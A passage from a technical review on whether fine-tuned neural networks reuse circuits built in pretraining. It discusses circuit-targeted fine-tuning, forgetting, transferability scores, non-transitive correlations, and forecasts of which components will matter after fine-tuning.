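In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) controlled which heads could learn, so their study bears on recruitment. They first searched two Llama models for a circuit that classifies Indonesian text as positive, negative or neutral. The circuit contained about 63 of 512 heads in the one-billion-parameter model and about 53 of 672 in the three-billion-parameter model. They then fine-tuned the models on the same task in four regional languages of Indonesia, with 25 to 100 examples per language.

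In what they call circuit-targeted supervised fine-tuning, they trained only the circuit's heads and the small normalisation layers. For comparison, they trained the same number of heads from outside the circuit, using three different selections: random heads, heads with almost no effect on sentiment, and heads that pushed against the right answer. In another comparison, they trained all the weights. The table gives percent accuracy on the target task and on two Indonesian tasks not used in fine-tuning, recognising emotions and recognising topics.

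| What could change | 1B: target | 1B: emotion | 1B: topic | 3B: target | 3B: emotion | 3B: topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.8 | 41.3 | 51.3 | 30.1 | 34.5 | 20.0 |
| Circuit heads | 54.4 | 40.2 | 69.3 | 58.7 | 36.8 | 68.5 |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 53.6 | 36.1 | 64.3 | 58.7 | 33.5 | 70.3 |
| Heads with almost no effect | 50.5 | 39.4 | 58.7 | 58.0 | 30.9 | 45.3 |
| Heads pushing the wrong way | 53.2 | 32.9 | 69.2 | 59.7 | 34.9 | 58.1 |
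| All weights | 55.3 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 60.1 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

In Nur'aini and colleagues' larger model, every method reached between 58.0% and 60.1% on the target task, although they had not selected models for equal accuracy. Training the circuit and training random heads outside it both gave 58.7%. In the smaller model, the heads with almost no effect on sentiment learned very little, while the other methods reached accuracies within about two points of one another.

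The damage to other abilities varied much more. In the smaller model, training random heads outside the circuit lowered the emotions score by about five points, while training the circuit lowered it by one. But training the random heads preserved Indonesian sentiment slightly better than training the circuit heads did (70.3% against 69.5% in the smaller model), and in the larger model it also did slightly better on topics. Training all the weights did far more damage than training either set of heads.

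Some of the apparent forgetting may be superficial. Guessing among five emotions would score 20%, so the fully fine-tuned model's score of 1.0% suggests that it had mostly stopped giving emotion labels. Perhaps it replied "positive" or "negative" to everything, in which case it could still have the old ability, hidden by a wrapper learned in fine-tuning.

The shared gains may be shallow too. Accuracy on topics rose a great deal without any training on topics. In the larger model, accuracy on Indonesian sentiment rose from 56% to about 77%, although none of the new examples were in Indonesian. The models probably learned, in part, to reply to such prompts with a single valid label. Many different heads could learn that, which would help explain why the choice of heads mattered so little for accuracy.

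Nur'aini and colleagues distinguish editing an existing mechanism from recruiting capacity outside it, but they infer recruitment from which heads they allowed to change. Their ablations show that the circuit mattered for the original task. In the larger model, switching it off removed 54% of the accuracy on Indonesian, compared with 4% for random heads outside it. But as in Chen and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the newly trained heads might only be sending better inputs to the frozen circuit. Testing this would require ablating both sets of heads after fine-tuning.

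*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (ICML 2026) searches for circuits in the fine-tuned models. It compares two ways of training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers to each question, and training makes the correct ones more likely.

To find a circuit, the researchers ran the model on a question and on an altered version of it, and gave each head h a mixture of its two outputs:

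ã_h = (1 − m_h) a_h(original) + m_h a_h(altered)

They then adjusted the numbers m_h, each between 0 and 1, to make the model give the answer to the altered question while switching as few heads as possible. The heads whose m_h ended up near 1 form the circuit.

The original model's circuit had 297 heads. The circuit after supervised fine-tuning had about 265 and included 52% of the original ones. After reinforcement learning, it had about 296 and included 68%. Each circuit contains about half of the model's heads, so a random set of 265 heads would include about 46% of the original circuit, and a random set of 296 about 51%. The overlap is therefore only about 6 points above chance after supervised fine-tuning, compared with about 17 points after reinforcement learning.

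This directly measures which heads matter, although it covers one model and leaves out the MLP layers. It doesn't compare the two methods at equal accuracy, because the paper groups its models into three bands of accuracy on the science questions (below 50%, 50% to 65%, and above 65%), and two models in the same band can still differ substantially. The two methods preserved similar shares of the circuit in the lowest band, and reinforcement learning preserved 15.8 points more in the highest. Supervised fine-tuning also learned the task faster, and reinforcement learning "may under-optimize new tasks", according to the abstract of *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. Reinforcement learning may therefore have preserved more of the circuit partly because it learned less of the task.

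The order of training further complicates the comparison. According to the paper's description of its method, reinforcement learning started from the supervised fine-tuned model. If so, the experiment compares one stage of training with two, rather than two methods applied to the same starting model. It is good evidence that fine-tuned models can differ in their circuits, but only suggestive evidence that they do so at the same accuracy.

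### Do the differences matter in use?

These differences might not trouble a practical developer. The BERT models behaved differently on questions that researchers designed to trip them up, and the image networks did so on images to which researchers had added boxes. If models with different mechanisms behave alike on everything a user is likely to enter, the mechanism makes no practical difference.

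How far this holds depends largely on how common the unusual inputs are. Let p be their share in actual use. If two models differ in accuracy by d_o on ordinary inputs and by d_u on unusual ones, their overall difference is

(1 − p) d_o + p d_u

Suppose two BERT models are equally accurate on ordinary examples, but one scores 5% on the word-overlap questions and the other 55%. If such questions make up 1% of use, the models differ by half a point overall, which few people would notice. If they make up 20%, the difference is ten points. The test set can't show which share is more realistic, because inputs that are rare in a test set may be common elsewhere. "The doctor visited the lawyer," for example, is an ordinary sentence. Even at 1%, the objection holds only if a mistake on an unusual input does no more harm than any other mistake, which would be risky to assume for a medical system.

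The BERT models also disagree on some ordinary examples. On average, two of them give the same label on 93.1% of the 9,815 test examples and differ on about 680. This is limited evidence against the objection, since two models with the same strategy could also disagree about borderline cases. McCoy and colleagues' figure averages over all pairs and doesn't separate those that share a strategy from those that don't.

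The objection fails more clearly when the developer wants the model to do anything besides the target task. Naming the emotion in an Indonesian sentence is an ordinary request, yet two fine-tuned versions of Nur'aini and colleagues' larger model that scored 58.7% and 60.1% on the target task scored 36.8% and 1.0% on emotions. The objection also fails if someone trains the model again later. The two story-writing models produced twists at the same rate until further training made their rates differ. A developer who had fine-tuned a model to stop doing something dangerous would want to know which kind of model it was.

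The objection can be sound for a narrow system. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to sort its customer emails, never trains it again, and regularly tests it on a fresh sample of incoming emails. If no type of mistake is especially serious, the company can choose between models by accuracy and ignore how they work. It would still have no evidence about which mechanism its model uses.

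## Whether a good accuracy predictor must also be informative about reuse

A developer who picks a model by its transferability score may hope that the score is also a guide to the mechanism the fine-tuned model will use. The reasoning would be:

1. The score predicts fine-tuned accuracy.
2. Models with higher fine-tuned accuracy tend to reuse more of what pretraining built.
3. Therefore the score predicts reuse.

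Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false, because two positive correlations don't guarantee a third. *Correlation and causation explained*, in Significance, retells a baseball example found by Langford, Schwertman and Owens. Among the New York Yankees' regular batters in 2000, players with more hits tended to have more triples (a correlation of 0.526) and more home runs (0.293), but players with more triples tended to have slightly fewer home runs (−0.096). With so few players, leaving out one unusual player was enough to change the last correlation to 0.067, reversing its sign. The usual benchmark is also small, with 11 image networks.

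### What two correlations imply about a third

For the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, we can calculate exactly which values the premises allow. Let S be the score, A the fine-tuned accuracy and R the amount of reuse, for example the share of accuracy a model loses when we ablate the pretrained circuit. We rescale each to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across the models. The correlation between any two is then the average of their product.

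Call the correlation between score and accuracy a, and the correlation between accuracy and reuse b. We can split S and R into a part that follows accuracy and a remainder:

S = aA + √(1 − a²) · U

R = bA + √(1 − b²) · V

U and V also have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and neither is correlated with A. Multiplying the two lines and averaging over the models gives

corr(S, R) = ab + c · √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

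where c is the correlation between U and V. Since c must lie between −1 and 1, the correlation between score and reuse can be anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The LessWrong forum post *When is correlation transitive*, which gives this derivation, also shows that both ends of the range are attainable.

If a score predicts accuracy well (a = 0.8) but accuracy is weakly related to reuse (b = 0.3), the correlation between the score and reuse can be anywhere in 0.24 ± 0.57, or from −0.33 to 0.81. The score could be an excellent predictor of reuse, or it could be negatively correlated with it. When a and b are positive, the correlation is guaranteed to be positive only if ab is larger than √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)), which simplifies to a² + b² > 1. With a = 0.8, b would have to exceed 0.6.

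Four invented models are enough to reach the bottom of the range:

| Model | Score | Fine-tuned accuracy | Accuracy lost without the pretrained circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 86% | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 88% | 40% |
| 3 | 2 | 90% | 60% |
| 4 | 4 | 92% | 50% |

The correlation here is 0.8 between score and accuracy and 0.32 between accuracy and reuse. But between score and reuse it is −0.32, as low as the formula allows. Model 2 scores higher than its accuracy warrants and reuses the least, while model 3 scores lower than its accuracy warrants and reuses the most. A developer who wanted as much reuse as possible and ranked the models by score would put model 3 third.

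The premises fix a and b, so the answer depends on c. Roughly, c measures whether a higher score goes with more reuse among equally accurate models. It could well be positive, since a score that rewards good pretrained features may favour models that keep using them. It could also be negative. Large networks did so well on the image benchmark that a fixed ranking beat LogME, so a score can predict accuracy well there by favouring large networks, whose spare capacity may make it easier for fine-tuning to build new mechanisms. Testing a score against accuracy gives no information about c, however many models the test includes.

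With no other information, the natural guess is c = 0, which gives a correlation of 0.24. The LessWrong post proves that the correlation is ab on average if the three variables are otherwise related at random. A predictor with this correlation would still forecast reuse poorly, because it would account for about 6% of the variation.

Benchmarks of transferability scores mostly report Kendall's tau, and the range this formula gives doesn't apply to tau. Counting pairs gives the limit for tau instead. Suppose a score orders 90% of pairs correctly by accuracy (a tau of 0.8), and the ordering by accuracy matches the ordering by reuse for 65% of pairs (a tau of 0.3). The score then orders at most 10% + 35% = 45% of pairs incorrectly by reuse, so its tau with reuse is at least 0.1. If there are no ties, the score's tau with reuse is always at least the sum of the other two taus minus 1.

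This is less reassuring than it looks beside the Pearson result, because a tau of 0.8 is a much stronger relationship than a Pearson correlation of 0.8, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.59 in normally distributed data. LogME's weighted tau with accuracy averaged 0.57 on the image benchmark. If all three taus use the same weights, the tau between accuracy and reuse would have to exceed 0.43 to guarantee that LogME's tau with reuse was positive on average.

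### When every model does well

Accuracy can't separate reuse from replacement when every model scores near 100%. Some models might use a pretrained circuit while others reach the same accuracy by any of the other routes described earlier. If all the models in a pool answer every test question correctly, their accuracies don't vary, so a correlation with accuracy is undefined.

Just below the ceiling, chance obscures the differences that remain. On a test with 1,000 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 99% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. Suppose the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and their chance errors are independent. Any correlation between true accuracy and reuse would then shrink by a factor of

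√(0.2² / (0.2² + 0.31²)) ≈ 0.54

in the measured accuracies. A correlation of 0.3 would look like 0.16.

Networks can have similar scores like this even well below 100%. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained six image-network designs to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, each from random weights and from weights pretrained on ImageNet. They measured AUC, the chance that a network scores an eye that needs a specialist higher than one that doesn't. All 12 average AUCs fell between 95.7% and 96.7%, although the largest network had over 20 times as many weights as the smallest. ResNet-50 reached 96.7% with pretraining and 96.4% without.

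The networks that started from random weights can't have reused anything from pretraining, yet their AUCs were almost as high as those of the pretrained networks. When Raghu and colleagues compared the top layers of the larger designs, two networks trained from different random weights resembled each other more than either resembled a pretrained one. Despite this internal difference, it would have been hard to tell from the AUCs alone which networks had been pretrained.

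A finer measure of performance can help when scores bunch together, as the margin did for the fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 small. But Chhabra and colleagues still had to look at the attention heads to learn what produced the larger margin.

### Scores computed on frozen features

Scores such as LogME and the k-NN score use only the pretrained network's features and the target labels, so one might argue that they must be informative about pretrained mechanisms, whatever outcome researchers test them against.

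In linear probing, a good accuracy predictor must also be informative about reuse, because the output layer can only use the pretrained features. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, so a good description of the starting features may not describe the final ones.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) showed how this happens in a simple linear network. In a small version of the argument, an input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The pretrained network computes the feature x₁ + x₂, and an output weight v multiplies it. The right answer is always 2(x₁ + x₂), but x₂ is 0 in every training example.

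Linear probing learns v = 2, which is correct for all inputs. Full fine-tuning from v = 1 moves both v and the feature's weight on x₁ to √2, so their product is 2. The feature's weight on x₂ gets no training signal and stays at 1, so the model now computes 2x₁ + 1.41x₂. It is still perfect on examples like the training data, where x₂ = 0, but it is wrong when x₂ isn't 0, because fine-tuning has distorted the feature.

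The paper's experiments fit this account. Averaged over ten datasets, full fine-tuning was two points more accurate on familiar kinds of examples (85% against 83%) and seven points less accurate on unfamiliar kinds (59% against 66%).

A defender of the scores could reply that good features give fine-tuning less reason to change them. There is something in this. In the linear network, if B is the list of feature weights, the push that a training example x with answer y gives to B is proportional to

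(y − v · Bx) · v · x

The first bracket is the model's current error. If the output layer already fits the data, this error is small and fine-tuning hardly changes the features. A high score suggests that such an output layer exists, but ordinary fine-tuning starts with a random one, so the early errors are large even when the features are excellent.

The same paper tried training the output layer first and then the whole network. This changed the features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did, while accuracy was only about one point higher on familiar examples and about ten points higher on unfamiliar ones. Both procedures start from the same network and data, so a score computed on the frozen features is identical for both. The score can't predict how much the features will change, because that depends on which procedure the developer later chooses.

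The model in the small example still relies on its pretrained feature, with one altered weight, so the feature was moved rather than replaced. *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) has evidence closer to replacement. It fine-tuned an ImageNet network on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and generated pictures of the patterns that individual channels respond to. Characteristic face patterns appeared after training on only 100 to 600 images. Before fine-tuning, the higher layers rarely showed anything very similar, although ImageNet does contain faces. The paper concludes that the network acquired these features during fine-tuning. If so, a score computed beforehand would have described a network without them. The small number of images leaves some doubt, since the parts of a face detector may already have been there, spread over several channels.

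### What the gain from pretraining measures

Fine-tuned accuracy may be the wrong outcome to measure, because a model can be accurate on an easy task without any help from pretraining. Measuring the gain from pretraining avoids this problem by comparing the fine-tuned model with the same architecture trained on the target task from random weights. If pretraining helped, the argument goes, the model must be using something that pretraining produced.

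Sorkhei and colleagues tested 23 existing measures and their k-NN score against both outcomes. They call fine-tuned accuracy the *absolute transfer performance*, and define the *relative transfer performance* as

(accuracy with pretraining − accuracy without) / accuracy with pretraining

A model that gets 96% with pretraining and 95% without has a relative performance of about 1%, while one that gets 60% with pretraining and 30% without has 50%. For the second outcome, they applied the same formula to the transferability scores, computing each one on both the pretrained network and a randomly initialised one.

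The table below gives some of their weighted taus. In the middle two columns, the pretraining data stay fixed and the score ranks 12 target datasets. These taus are averaged over four choices of pretraining data. In the last two columns, the target stays fixed and the score ranks 11 network designs, which is closer to a developer's problem. These taus are averaged over the 12 targets.

| Predictor | Ranking targets: accuracy | Ranking targets: gain | Ranking networks: accuracy | Ranking networks: gain |
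|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness of target images to pretraining images | −0.30 | 0.70 | n/a | n/a |
| Fewer classes in the target | 0.55 | −0.63 | n/a | n/a |
| NCE | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.45 | −0.47 |
| N-LEEP | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| k-NN | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

(Closeness is the average of several measures of the distance between two sets of images, with the sign reversed. NCE measures how well the old labels predict the new ones.)

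When the target images were close to the pretraining images, pretraining helped more, but the final accuracy tended to be lower. Task difficulty probably explains much of this. When Sorkhei and colleagues varied only the number of classes, closeness correlated negatively with accuracy (tau = −0.93) and positively with the gain from pretraining (tau = 0.93). Tasks with many classes are harder, but pretraining helps more with them.

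Among the transferability scores, NCE shows most strikingly that predicting accuracy differs from predicting the gain from pretraining. When it ranks networks, its tau is moderately positive for accuracy and almost equally negative for gain. So even if gain were a perfect measure of reuse, a score's success at predicting accuracy wouldn't show that it could predict reuse. The k-NN score does best because it predicts both accuracy and gain. If gain were the same as reuse, the k-NN score would predict reuse very well across targets and moderately well across networks.

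### Gains that don't come from pretrained features

Gain and reuse aren't the same thing. Raghu and colleagues showed this with a simple replacement for the pretrained weights. For each layer of ResNet-50, they calculated the mean and variance of the pretrained weights, then drew new random weights with that mean and variance. The new network has the scale of the pretrained one but none of its features. These are the AUCs on the retina task after training on different numbers of images:

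| Starting weights | 10,000 images | 50,000 images | 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 94.8% | 95.7% | 96.0% |
| Random, with the pretrained scale | 94.4% | 95.5% | 95.8% |
| Ordinary random | 93.3% | 95.3% | 95.9% |

With 10,000 images, pretraining brought a gain of 1.5 points, and the network with only the right scale got 1.1 of them. We can write the split as

P − I = (P − M) + (M − I)

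where P, M and I are the results from pretrained weights, from random weights with the pretrained scale and from ordinary random weights. Here that is 1.5 = 0.4 + 1.1. At 100,000 images the differences are too small to split sensibly.

The 0.4 does not measure the amount of reuse. If good features and good scaling can each provide the same benefit, removing only the features does little damage, even if the pretrained network was using them. The same problem arises with backup heads. But the split does show that most of a gain can be available without any inherited features.

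Raghu and colleagues found that any feature reuse occurred mostly in the lowest layers. Using pretrained weights for just the first layer gave the largest single improvement in training speed. Even in that layer, pretrained weights weren't essential, since filters generated from a standard edge-detection formula worked equally well.

The split varies with the network and the data. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (Matsoukas, Haslum et al., 2022) compared the same three kinds of starting weights. On chest X-rays and tissue images, two older image networks gained little, and most of that gain came from the scale of the weights. A transformer called DeiT gained a lot on the same images, and the whole benefit depended on the actual pretrained weights. On photographs of skin, the medical dataset most like ImageNet, every network showed evidence of feature reuse. A forecaster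 who knew only that pretraining had helped could not tell which of these cases applied.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, made the pretrained features useless by altering the images. They cut each target image into square blocks and shuffled them, using smaller and smaller blocks down to single pixels. In the most extreme version they also mixed up the colours. The shuffled images keep the same set of pixel values but have no recognisable shapes, so a detector for wheels or ears is of no use.

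On photographs and clip art, the relative gain from pretraining shrank as the blocks got smaller, which is what we would expect if the gain came from reused features. It did not shrink on Quickdraw, a set of rough line drawings. Pretrained networks also kept learning at a fairly steady speed as the blocks shrank, while networks trained from scratch slowed sharply. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that feature reuse is very important, especially when the target images look like the pretraining images, but that much of the benefit, particularly to training speed, comes from other factors.

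They also offer evidence in favour of reuse. Two networks fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained weights on chest X-rays ended up with similar features, which Neyshabur and colleagues take as a sign that both were reusing the same ones. Their similarity measure is 1 for features that match up to rotation and scale:

| Networks compared | First layer | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
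|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned and original pretrained | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Two fine-tuned | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Fine-tuned and trained from scratch | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The first row makes this less convincing for the later layers. In every layer, the two fine-tuned networks resemble each other more than either resembles the original, and by the last stage they have almost no similarity to the original. Their shared starting point may have led both to learn the same new features. The numbers for the first layer are consistent with reuse.

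### Pretraining on brackets and stacks

Newer experiments with *procedural data*, sequences that a simple algorithm generates, show that pretraining can do more than put the weights in a convenient range, which the results on weight scale suggest is its main effect. Procedural data contain no words or facts, so any benefit to a later task must come from something more abstract.

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on strings of correctly nested brackets and then on a recall task. In each example of the task, the model sees 30 pairs of symbols and has to give the partner of one symbol. Training on the brackets first raised accuracy from 10% to 98%.

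Jiang and colleagues then ruled out some simple explanations. Shuffling the procedural sequences, which kept the symbols but removed their structure, lowered performance to the level of no pretraining. Shuffling the pretrained weights within each layer, which keeps their scale exactly, removed most of the benefit. Training the models to have sharper attention in general didn't reproduce the benefit. The gain on recall therefore depends on a precise arrangement of the weights. Pretraining plausibly helps because closing a bracket and finding a symbol's partner both require looking back for the matching item.

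An earlier paper from the same group shows that this also varies by task. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, used a scale on which 1 is the full benefit of the pretrained weights and 0 is a random start:

(result with altered weights − result from random start) / (result with pretrained weights − result from random start)

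After shuffling, recall and addition lost most of their benefit, while sorting and language modelling kept part of theirs.

The same paper contains a case where the gain greatly understates what pretraining had built. A model pretrained to copy its input reached only 18.8% on the recall task when all its weights carried over. When Shinnick and colleagues kept only the attention layers and reset the rest to random values, it reached 99.0%. The attention layers held a very useful structure, but the pretrained MLP layers got in the way. (These are averages over networks with only two layers, and repeated runs of similar experiments varied widely.)

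Both papers alter the weights before fine-tuning starts, so they test whether the structure is needed for learning (grade 4). They don't show that the finished model still uses its former bracket-matching heads to match symbols.

A standard predictor such as perplexity can fail to show the benefit in language models. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) began training small language models on a task that simulates a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. This warm-up used as little as 1% of the training data. Models with and without it had comparable perplexity, but the warm-up raised scores by up to 3.9 points on a test whose questions require combining several facts. A queue, in which the first item added is the first removed, didn't produce the same gains.

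The contrast with the queue suggests that the benefit depends on what the models learned from the stack, since the effect of scaling alone would probably depend less on the task. The paper also reports that the warm-up greatly sped up the learning of longer chains of reasoning, and that the advantage lasted through billions of further tokens. This could be because the model still uses a stack mechanism, or because that mechanism only helped it learn something else.

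The gain from pretraining can also be zero when reuse is complete. Suppose a pretrained model has a good circuit for naming the receiver in our stories, and the model still relies on that circuit after fine-tuning. With enough training stories, the same architecture could learn an equally good circuit from random weights. The gain would then be zero, even though ablating the inherited circuit would ruin the fine-tuned model's performance. Something close to this happened in Fittschen and colleagues' experiment, where the advantage of inherited induction heads nearly disappeared as the model without pretraining formed its own. Because the gain only compares models with different training histories, finding out which circuits the fine-tuned model depends on requires an experiment inside that model.

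### Whether accuracy and reuse go together in practice

Accuracy and reuse could still be strongly correlated in the cases developers care about. The formula allows −0.33 but doesn't make that value likely, and people often rely on imperfect correlations.

There is good reason to expect such a correlation when training data are scarce, because a few dozen examples are seldom enough to learn a complicated mechanism from scratch. A model that does well after seeing so few has probably inherited most of what it needs. On the retina task, pretraining improved ResNet-50's performance by 2.4 points with 5,000 images and by 0.1 with 100,000. These gains don't measure reuse, but they fit the idea that inherited structure matters less for performance as data become plentiful. If so, b could be high for small target datasets and close to zero for large ones.

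The choice of models also matters. A pool that includes networks with poor or no pretraining will tend to have some models with low accuracy and little reuse, which raises b. A developer usually chooses among several good pretrained models, where the correlation may be much weaker. Mixing tasks can mislead similarly. If pretraining happened to build good circuits for the easy tasks, accuracy and reuse will rise together across tasks, even if the more accurate of two models on the same task is no more likely to be reusing a pretrained mechanism.

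Medical researchers face the same problem with surrogate endpoints. A trial may measure a drug's effect on blood pressure rather than on strokes, which would take years to observe. *Qualitative evaluation of associations by the transitivity of the association signs* (2014), a statistics paper on when the sign of an association carries over through a middle variable, cites Prentice's 1989 criterion for such substitutes. Under this criterion, a treatment that has no effect on the substitute should have no effect on the real outcome either.

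In Lubana and colleagues' experiment with planted boxes, the fine-tuning method changed the model's mechanism but hardly affected its accuracy on the target task, so accuracy could not substitute for measuring the mechanism. They designed the method to do this, so accuracy may fail less badly for ordinary fine-tuned models.

To show that accuracy can stand in for reuse, researchers would have to fine-tune a range of pretrained models on the same task, measure reuse in each by ablation or patching, and find that the more accurate models reuse more. The result would have to hold within single tasks and for models left out of the original analysis. If a score's Pearson correlation with accuracy is only 0.6, then b, the correlation between accuracy and reuse, would have to exceed 0.8 to guarantee that the score correlates positively with reuse. The circuit studies described so far cover too few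 pretrained models to estimate b.

Anyone who had measured reuse in that many models could compare it with the score directly, without using accuracy. Using accuracy would help only if b turned out to be high and stable across tasks, because researchers could then draw conclusions about reuse from the thousands of accuracies they already have.

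## Attempts to predict the mechanism itself

A few researchers have tried to predict what a fine-tuned model will use rather than how well it will score. Earlier attempts predicted which information the model would base its answers on, such as grammar or word overlap. A method from August 2026 predicts which components will matter, which is much closer to predicting a mechanism.

### How easily a model learns a feature

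Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, studied when a fine-tuned language model will rely on a shortcut. They considered the word-overlap errors that McCoy and colleagues had found in BERT, and proposed that reliance on a shortcut depends on how easily the model can extract the shortcut feature and the intended one, and on how many training examples contradict the shortcut.

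A feature here is a yes-or-no property of a sentence. The target feature always gives the right answer, while the spurious feature tends to occur with it in the training data. In one task, a model judges whether sentences containing "ever" are grammatical. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical because the negation is in the right position. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is ungrammatical because the negation is in the wrong position. A model that only looks for a negative word will accept both.

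Lovering and colleagues measured ease of extraction by *description length*, the number of bits needed to send someone the labels for a feature if that person already has the sentences. The sender goes through the data in blocks:

1. Send the labels of a small first block at one bit each.
2. Train a classifier on the labels sent so far, starting from the pretrained model.
3. Use its predictions to compress the labels of the next, larger block, then return to step 2.

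A label to which the classifier gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so the total is

L = n₁ + Σ_{k≥2} Σ_{i in block k} −log₂ p_{k−1}(y_i | x_i)

where n₁ is the size of the first block and p_{k−1} is the classifier trained on all the blocks before block k. A label costs 0.15 bits if the classifier gave it a probability of 0.9, and 6.6 bits if it gave it 0.01. The total is small when the classifier learns the feature from few examples. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that this way of counting suits fine-tuning, because it doesn't require a separate estimate of how complex the model is.

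The predictor is the ratio L(spurious)/L(target), which is above 1 when the target feature is the easier one to learn.

To test it, Lovering and colleagues built 20 datasets of artificial English sentences, each pairing a target feature with a spurious one. They began with 2,000 sentences, half with both features and half with neither, and added counterexamples that had only the spurious feature, in shares from 0% to 50%. For each pair they recorded the smallest share of counterexamples at which the fine-tuned model became nearly perfect. These are the rank correlations between that share and the description lengths:

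| Model | Ratio | Spurious feature alone | Target feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.08 |

The easier the target feature is to extract relative to the spurious one, the fewer counterexamples the model needs before it relies on the target feature. This relative ease predicts what a fine-tuned model will rely on, and it does so well for BERT. But for RoBERTa and GPT-2, nearly all of the predictive power comes from how easily the model can extract the spurious feature. The ease of extracting the target feature, which bears most on whether pretraining had built something useful, has almost no predictive power by itself in those models.

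They checked behaviour by looking at a model's errors on counterexamples, but these errors don't show whether the model computes the target feature with inherited heads or new ones.

The predictor can't separate these cases either, because Lovering and colleagues let all the weights change while training the classifiers. A short description length therefore means that the model learns the feature quickly, whether or not it already had the feature. Description lengths also predicted which feature a small network would rely on, even though it had no pretraining and so nothing to reuse. The network read sequences of ten numbers, and the spurious feature was the presence of a 2. When the target feature was the presence of a 1, which was about as easy to learn, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training data were counterexamples. When the target was that the first and last numbers match,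 the spurious feature's description length was only 0.001 times the target's, and the network kept relying on the spurious feature even when a large part of the data were counterexamples.

Lovering and colleagues say they haven't established a causal link. They suggest training on an intermediate task to change how extractable a feature is, then checking whether this also changes which feature the fine-tuned model uses.

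Later work has extended the idea but kept the same kind of outcome. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) computed the same ratio for models that it then trained by reinforcement learning. Across five random seeds per measurement, the ratios ran from 0.19 to 5.64, with standard deviations of at most about a fifth of the value, so the measure is reasonably repeatable. For images, *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes a 2020 finding by Hermann and Lampinen that, given two equally predictive features, a network usually favours the one that a linear classifier could read more easily before training.

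*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses description length to predict how a network's preference changes with the amount of data. The total cost of a dataset D under a model M is

L(D; M) = L(M) + L(D | M)

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and the second is the number needed to send the labels once the receiver has the model. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty per example, while the true rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves none. The shortcut then needs fewer bits in total until there are 1,800 examples, after which the true rule needs fewer. The paper reports that its theory accurately predicts how networks behave on data unlike their training data, which is also a test of the networks' answers.

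### Extrapolating from a tiny trial run

Another way to forecast the result of fine-tuning is to do a short trial run. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) combine measurements from such a run with a description of the dataset to predict how well a model will perform. They tested this on more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs of one language model. *Beyond Static Interpretability*, by Chen, Zhu and Wang, uses a trial run to predict which components will matter. Chen, Zhu and Wang had all worked on the circuit-distance study, which found that circuits move during fine-tuning and called for a way to forecast where they end up.

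Their starting point is the attribution score, the same kind of gradient-based estimate that circuit searches use, here for a component a:

E(a) = (A(x) − A(x′)) · ∂f/∂a

Here A(x) is the component's activation on the original input, A(x′) is its activation on an altered one, and ∂f/∂a is the gradient of the model's output. The forecast then goes like this:

1. Compute the attribution scores in the pretrained model, whose weights are θ.
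2. Fine-tune a copy on 1% of the training data, for a single pass, at 1% of the normal learning rate. Call the small change in the weights Δθ.
3. Compute S(θ), the rate at which each component's score changes as the weights change.
4. Extrapolate along the same direction, K times as far as the trial run went:

 E_forecast(a) = E(a) + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

5. Average the results over ten values of K and rank the components.

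The formula in step 4 extrapolates a component's score by multiplying the number of trial-sized steps, K, by the average of the slopes at the start and end. Suppose K = 50 and a component's pretrained score is 0.01, with a slope of 0.001 per step at the start and 0.003 at the end. Its forecast score is 0.01 + 0.002 × 50 = 0.11. A second component starts at 0.04 but rises by only 0.0002 per step throughout, so its forecast is 0.05. The forecast ranks the first component higher, although it was less important in the pretrained model. The extrapolated part typically makes up most of the forecast, and Chen, Zhu and Wang report that it is at least ten times the pretrained score even for the highest-ranked components.

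The derivation assumes that the weights keep moving in the direction of the trial run, but real fine-tuning changes direction as the model learns. K also isn't really a measure of how far the weights move. If the full run moved them as steadily as the trial did, they would go about 30,000 times as far (100 times the learning rate, 100 times the data and three passes instead of one). The true figure is lower because updates shrink and partly cancel out, but the values of K that worked best were all below about 80.

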